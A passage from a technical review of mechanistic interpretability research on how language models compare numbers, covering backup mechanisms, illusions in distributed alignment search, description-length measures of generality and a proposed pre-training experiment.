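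The hydra effect weakens the negative results on GPT-2. Hanna and colleagues removed the main PCA directions of the year code, and separately applied LEACE to the heads' outputs. Neither intervention destroyed the model's ability. GPT-2 may not use the code, or other components may have supplied the missing information. The hydra effect was observed during factual recall in a different model, so it doesn't establish that this happened in GPT-2. It is a realistic possibility, though, because earlier work had found "backup heads" in GPT-2 small on a task about names.

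Because a model can have backup mechanisms, a successful patch also doesn't show that the model depends on the patched mechanism. Suppose a model compares numbers with both a magnitude code and a digit table, and the magnitude code normally has more influence. Swapping the magnitude would change the answer, but removing it would do little harm, because the digit table would still work. Nanda's network similarly contained both memorised answers and a general algorithm for thousands of training passes.

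Researchers can measure much of this compensation. McGrath and colleagues note that it is usually incomplete, so ablations are still somewhat informative. Researchers can also remove a code while holding later components at their original activity, or remove the code and the suspected backup together. If each removal alone does little harm, but removing both does much more harm than removing random directions, the model has two routes and there is no single answer to which one it uses.

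### Searches that find what they look for

DAS trains a direction until swapping activations along it gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. This training can therefore create a connection that the model doesn't normally use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare their results with an "interpretability illusion" that Makelov, Lange and colleagues described in 2024.

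The illusion needs two directions. Suppose that part of a model's state is (p, q), where p is 1 if the first number is larger and −1 if it isn't, but later layers ignore p. On normal prompts q is always 0, but if something pushed it up to 1, the model would choose the first number. Now take a source prompt with the state (1, 0) and a base prompt with the state (−1, 0), and swap along the diagonal between the two directions:

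new state = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The swap has turned a difference in p into a change in q, and the model chooses the first number. It looks as if p controls the answer, although the model never uses p.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that a real variable can also lie partly along a direction that later layers ignore. If p and q rise and fall together on normal prompts, the model encodes the variable along the diagonal. One way to tell a real variable from a false one is to check whether the state after the swap resembles states that occur naturally.

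That check isn't always enough, because the direction that changes the output may also be active on normal prompts. Sutter and colleagues looked for a variable in Llama-3.1-8B that records whether adding the last digits of two numbers produces a carry. Swapping "no carry" from 18 + 11 = 29 into 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, should change the answer to 81. A search using the rotations that DAS normally uses couldn't reliably find such a variable. A slightly more flexible search, which could also stretch and skew two coordinates, found a plane in which the swaps worked.

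The researchers then moved states around this plane. Whether a sum had a carry varied along one diagonal, but moving along the other changed the answer by 10. Removing the whole plane lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Backup routes could partly explain why the drop was so small. But the same kind of search could also link the carry to changes other than 10, and could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia-1B writes "is" or "are".

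Sutter and colleagues also prove when this can happen. If one direction separates the inputs cleanly, another direction steers the output, and the states are spaced widely enough, then some invertible linear map connects the two directions. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers the rotations used in ordinary DAS, so a high IIA from that method isn't conclusive either.

The evidence for the number directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is stronger than the evidence for the carry variable. In the plane that Hindupur and colleagues found, pairs with a larger first number already lie on one side of a line, and moving the state across that line changes the answer. Sutter and colleagues saw the same alignment in their example of a real variable, which tracks whether a subject is singular or plural. Hindupur and colleagues also found one of the plane's two directions with PCA, which doesn't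 optimise for an effect on the answer. No one has yet tested how much accuracy Qwen loses without the plane.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limits on the map, any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the task. Their assumptions are fairly mild, the main one being that every input produces a different internal state. A complicated enough map can then be, in effect, a lookup table that identifies each input from its state and moves that state wherever the algorithm requires.

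The test used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. With a powerful non-linear map, IIA reached 100% even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. But the map did badly on names that weren't in the map's training data.

Defenders of causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, don't accept unrestricted maps. Geiger and colleagues define what a network implements relative to a permitted class of maps, and argue that generalisation and prediction are the best guide to what it implements. The failure on new names supports this view. For comparison, a researcher could train the search on numbers below 50, test it on larger ones, and run the same search on an untrained network. In Wu's study of Alpaca, a rotation trained on one price bracket worked on another, so it passed a test like the first.

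Even a careful search may find several explanations that fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that many algorithms can match the same network. For example, suppose a state contains x and y − x. A linear map turns these into x and y, so we could say that the model represents both numbers, or that it represents one number and the difference. Both descriptions predict the same results from a swap, as long as we translate the swap into each description's variables. Similarly, all four hypotheses in the study of quantities with units scored well above chance.

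This ambiguity matters less for choosing between a lookup table and a number representation than for a complete account of the network. The network uses a number representation whether it encodes the pair (x, y) or the pair (x, y − x). To make the choice, we need to know which inputs share a mechanism, and that can be the same under several equivalent descriptions.

### A general rule that calls a small table

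The digit table with a place-value rule fits both labels. Finding the first place where two numbers differ is a general procedure, but the model has memorised that 3 is less than 4. The column addition children learn at school has the same structure. Geiger and colleagues note that we commonly describe computations at several levels of detail, so "it follows a general rule" and "it looks up the answer" can both be true of one model.

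The word "heuristic" has a similar problem. In their study of quantities, Sasaki and colleagues call a cue a heuristic if using it alone would sometimes give the wrong answer. By this definition, comparing only the first digits is a heuristic, because it can't order 41 and 49. But comparing the first digits is also the first step of an exact procedure. Nikankin and colleagues identify heuristics by looking at which inputs activate a neuron, so the two groups could classify the same component differently.

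Suppose that a model compares numbers perfectly with a digit table, and that each digit in each place has its own direction in the model's state. The main tests would give these results:

| Test | Result for the digit table | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | Attention heads bring the digits together and MLPs compare them | Either |
| Pairs left out of training at random | Right | Representation |
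| Rare numbers | Right, because every digit is common | Representation |
| Longer numbers | Right while the digits line up | Representation |
| Close numbers | No harder than others | Table |
| New notations | Right if early layers turn them into digits | Representation |
| "Smaller than" | Right if a later step reverses the answer | Representation |
| Other kinds of sentence | Right if they use the same digits and table | Representation |
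| Linear probe for size | Succeeds, because a weighted sum of the digits gives the value | Representation |
| Probe for digits or Fourier features | Succeeds | Representation |
| Removing the direction for size | Little effect | Table |
| Swapping only the size | Little or unreliable effect | Table |
| Swapping a whole digit | Answer changes as predicted | Representation |
| Neuron analysis | Some neurons respond to single pairs of digits | Table |
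| Training without 3 against 4 | Wrong wherever those digits decide | Table |
| Removing low-curvature weights, measured on a random half of the pairs | Both halves suffer about equally | Representation |
| The same removal, measured without 3 against 4 | Comparisons that depend on 3 against 4 suffer most | Table |

The digit table mostly looks like a representation when a test varies whole numbers, and like a table when a test isolates pairs of digits or changes only the overall size. A researcher who tested it only on random held-out pairs would call it general, but if the comparison of 3 with 4 were left out of training, it would fail on 220 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers because it had not memorised that one fact.

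Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seems to combine general and stored parts the other way round. Its code for size is general, but the neurons that use it cover limited ranges. In the algorithm that Hindupur and colleagues propose, the result of each local comparison is

Cᵢ = [first number > second number] × [the pair lies in region i],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. The first factor is a general comparison, and the second limits it to a region.

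Whether a model memorises or generalises is still a meaningful question if we specify which level of the mechanism we mean. If a model compares numbers using a memorised table of digit pairs, learning that 3 is less than 4 helps it compare 32 with 45, 731 with 748, and every other pair of numbers decided by those two digits. It doesn't help with pairs decided by 3 and 5. We can describe how far the model generalises in this way without calling the whole mechanism a table or a representation.

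### Measuring degrees of generality

One candidate for a graded measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write down a mechanism and correct its errors:

total length = bits for the mechanism + bits for the exceptions.

For comparisons, the storage costs are roughly as follows. The last two columns leave out the short rule that uses the stored items:

| Largest number | Full table | A stored place for each number | Digit table |
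|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10,000 bits | 700 bits | 160 bits |
| 9,999 | 100 million bits | 140,000 bits | 160 bits |
| 999,999 | 1 trillion bits | 20 million bits | 160 bits |

How fast the description length grows is more informative than its value at any one size. Description length also gives a reason to prefer addition to quus, because describing quus takes extra bits to specify its threshold and the 5. Imperfect rules can be measured the same way. If a rule gets 100 of the 10,000 two-digit comparisons wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 800 bits, so the rule still describes the model far more briefly than a table would.

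The measure can't distinguish a full table from a perfect rule if we apply it only to a model's answers, because both produce the same answers and these have a single shortest description. Researchers would also have to describe what the model does after swaps and removals. The result would then depend on the language of the description and on how complex a map they allow between the description and the network. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never agreed on a solution, though they tried measuring a probe's description length, limiting its ability to memorise, and weighing its accuracy against its complexity.

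A more practical measure is the range of numbers over which one mechanism works. To measure this, a researcher identifies components using one group of numbers and tests the same components on others. In Qwen2.5-3B, the same two heads had the largest effects for numbers with two, four and eight digits. Hindupur's direction for three-digit numbers is weaker evidence of a wide range because it came from a new search.

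Researchers have to measure the range separately for each step. Barman and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to write formulas for 214 school word problems and then apply them to new problems with the same structure. It wrote 191 correct formulas and, using those, got 181 of the new answers right with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest number had 13 digits. The model could write a general rule but couldn't apply it reliably to all numbers. A failure at larger numbers can also come from poor alignment or poor number codes, so researchers need to find out which step failed.

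A third possible test is to teach a model a false comparison and see how far the error spreads. A researcher could fine-tune it to rank 32 above 45, then test all other pairs. If the model uses a full table, only that pair should change. If it uses a digit table, the error should affect all 220 ordered pairs in which comparing 3 with 4 decides the answer. If it uses a magnitude code, the error should mainly affect comparisons between 32 or 45 and nearby numbers. This test fits the definition of a lookup table most closely, but fine-tuning might add a special exception for 32 and 45 instead of changing the model's existing mechanism. The range measure avoids that problem because it doesn't change the weights.

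### Withholding comparisons during pre-training

The best experiment for telling these explanations apart would control which comparisons appear in a model's pre-training data, then intervene on the trained model. Barman and colleagues did part of this when they left longer numbers out of fine-tuning, but they had no control over the models' earlier training and didn't intervene on the number codes.

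It wouldn't need a large model, since the Pythia model with 160 million parameters learned the greater-than task as fast as the larger ones. A researcher could train models of that size on ordinary text with numbers up to 999, in three versions:

- One version leaves out comparisons of a random 1% of pairs.
- Another leaves out every comparison between two numbers from 400 to 499, which is also 1% of pairs.
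- The last leaves out every comparison that depends on 3 against 4, or about 2% of pairs.

The numbers should stay in the text, because a model that had never seen 450 could fail just because it lacked a good representation of it. Fu and colleagues found that last digits became harder to read when they stopped numbers from interacting during training. The filter should therefore remove only passages that put the chosen numbers in order, and researchers should use probes to check that the model still represents those numbers normally. Each version also needs several training runs, since networks can learn different algorithms from the same data.

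The researcher would then look for directions that encode size, using only comparisons that the model had met in training. Suppose the model correctly says that 610 is larger than 250. The intervention changes the size of 250 to that of 450, and the size of 610 to that of 430, while leaving the digits alone. Both sizes now fall in the withheld range and their order is reversed. The mechanisms predict different combinations of results:

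| Mechanism | Random pairs withheld | 400 to 499 withheld | 3 against 4 withheld | Sizes moved into the withheld range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | Chance | Chance | Chance | Answer stays the same |
| Local comparators | Right | Wrong where no comparator covers the pair | Right | Unreliable |
| Digit table | Right | Right | Chance | Answer stays the same |
| Magnitude code | Right | Right | Right | Answer is reversed |

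If the model fails on 430 and 450, the researcher can help locate the fault with the opposite intervention, which gives these numbers the sizes of 230 and 250, a pair the model has learned to compare. If the model now answers correctly, the rest of its mechanism works and the problem is confined to the withheld range. Probes can then show whether the model had placed 430 and 450 in the right order. If it had, it lacks a working comparator for that range.

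The precautions for earlier interventions also apply here. The search should fail on an untrained network, and the swapped states should resemble natural ones. Removing the directions should hurt performance more than removing random ones, with later layers held fixed to limit how much they compensate for the removal.

A local comparator that covers 350 to 550 could still pass, because it would have learned from pairs such as 380 and 450. The researcher should repeat the experiment with wider gaps, such as 300 to 599. The width at which the model begins to fail would indicate how wide a range its comparators cover.
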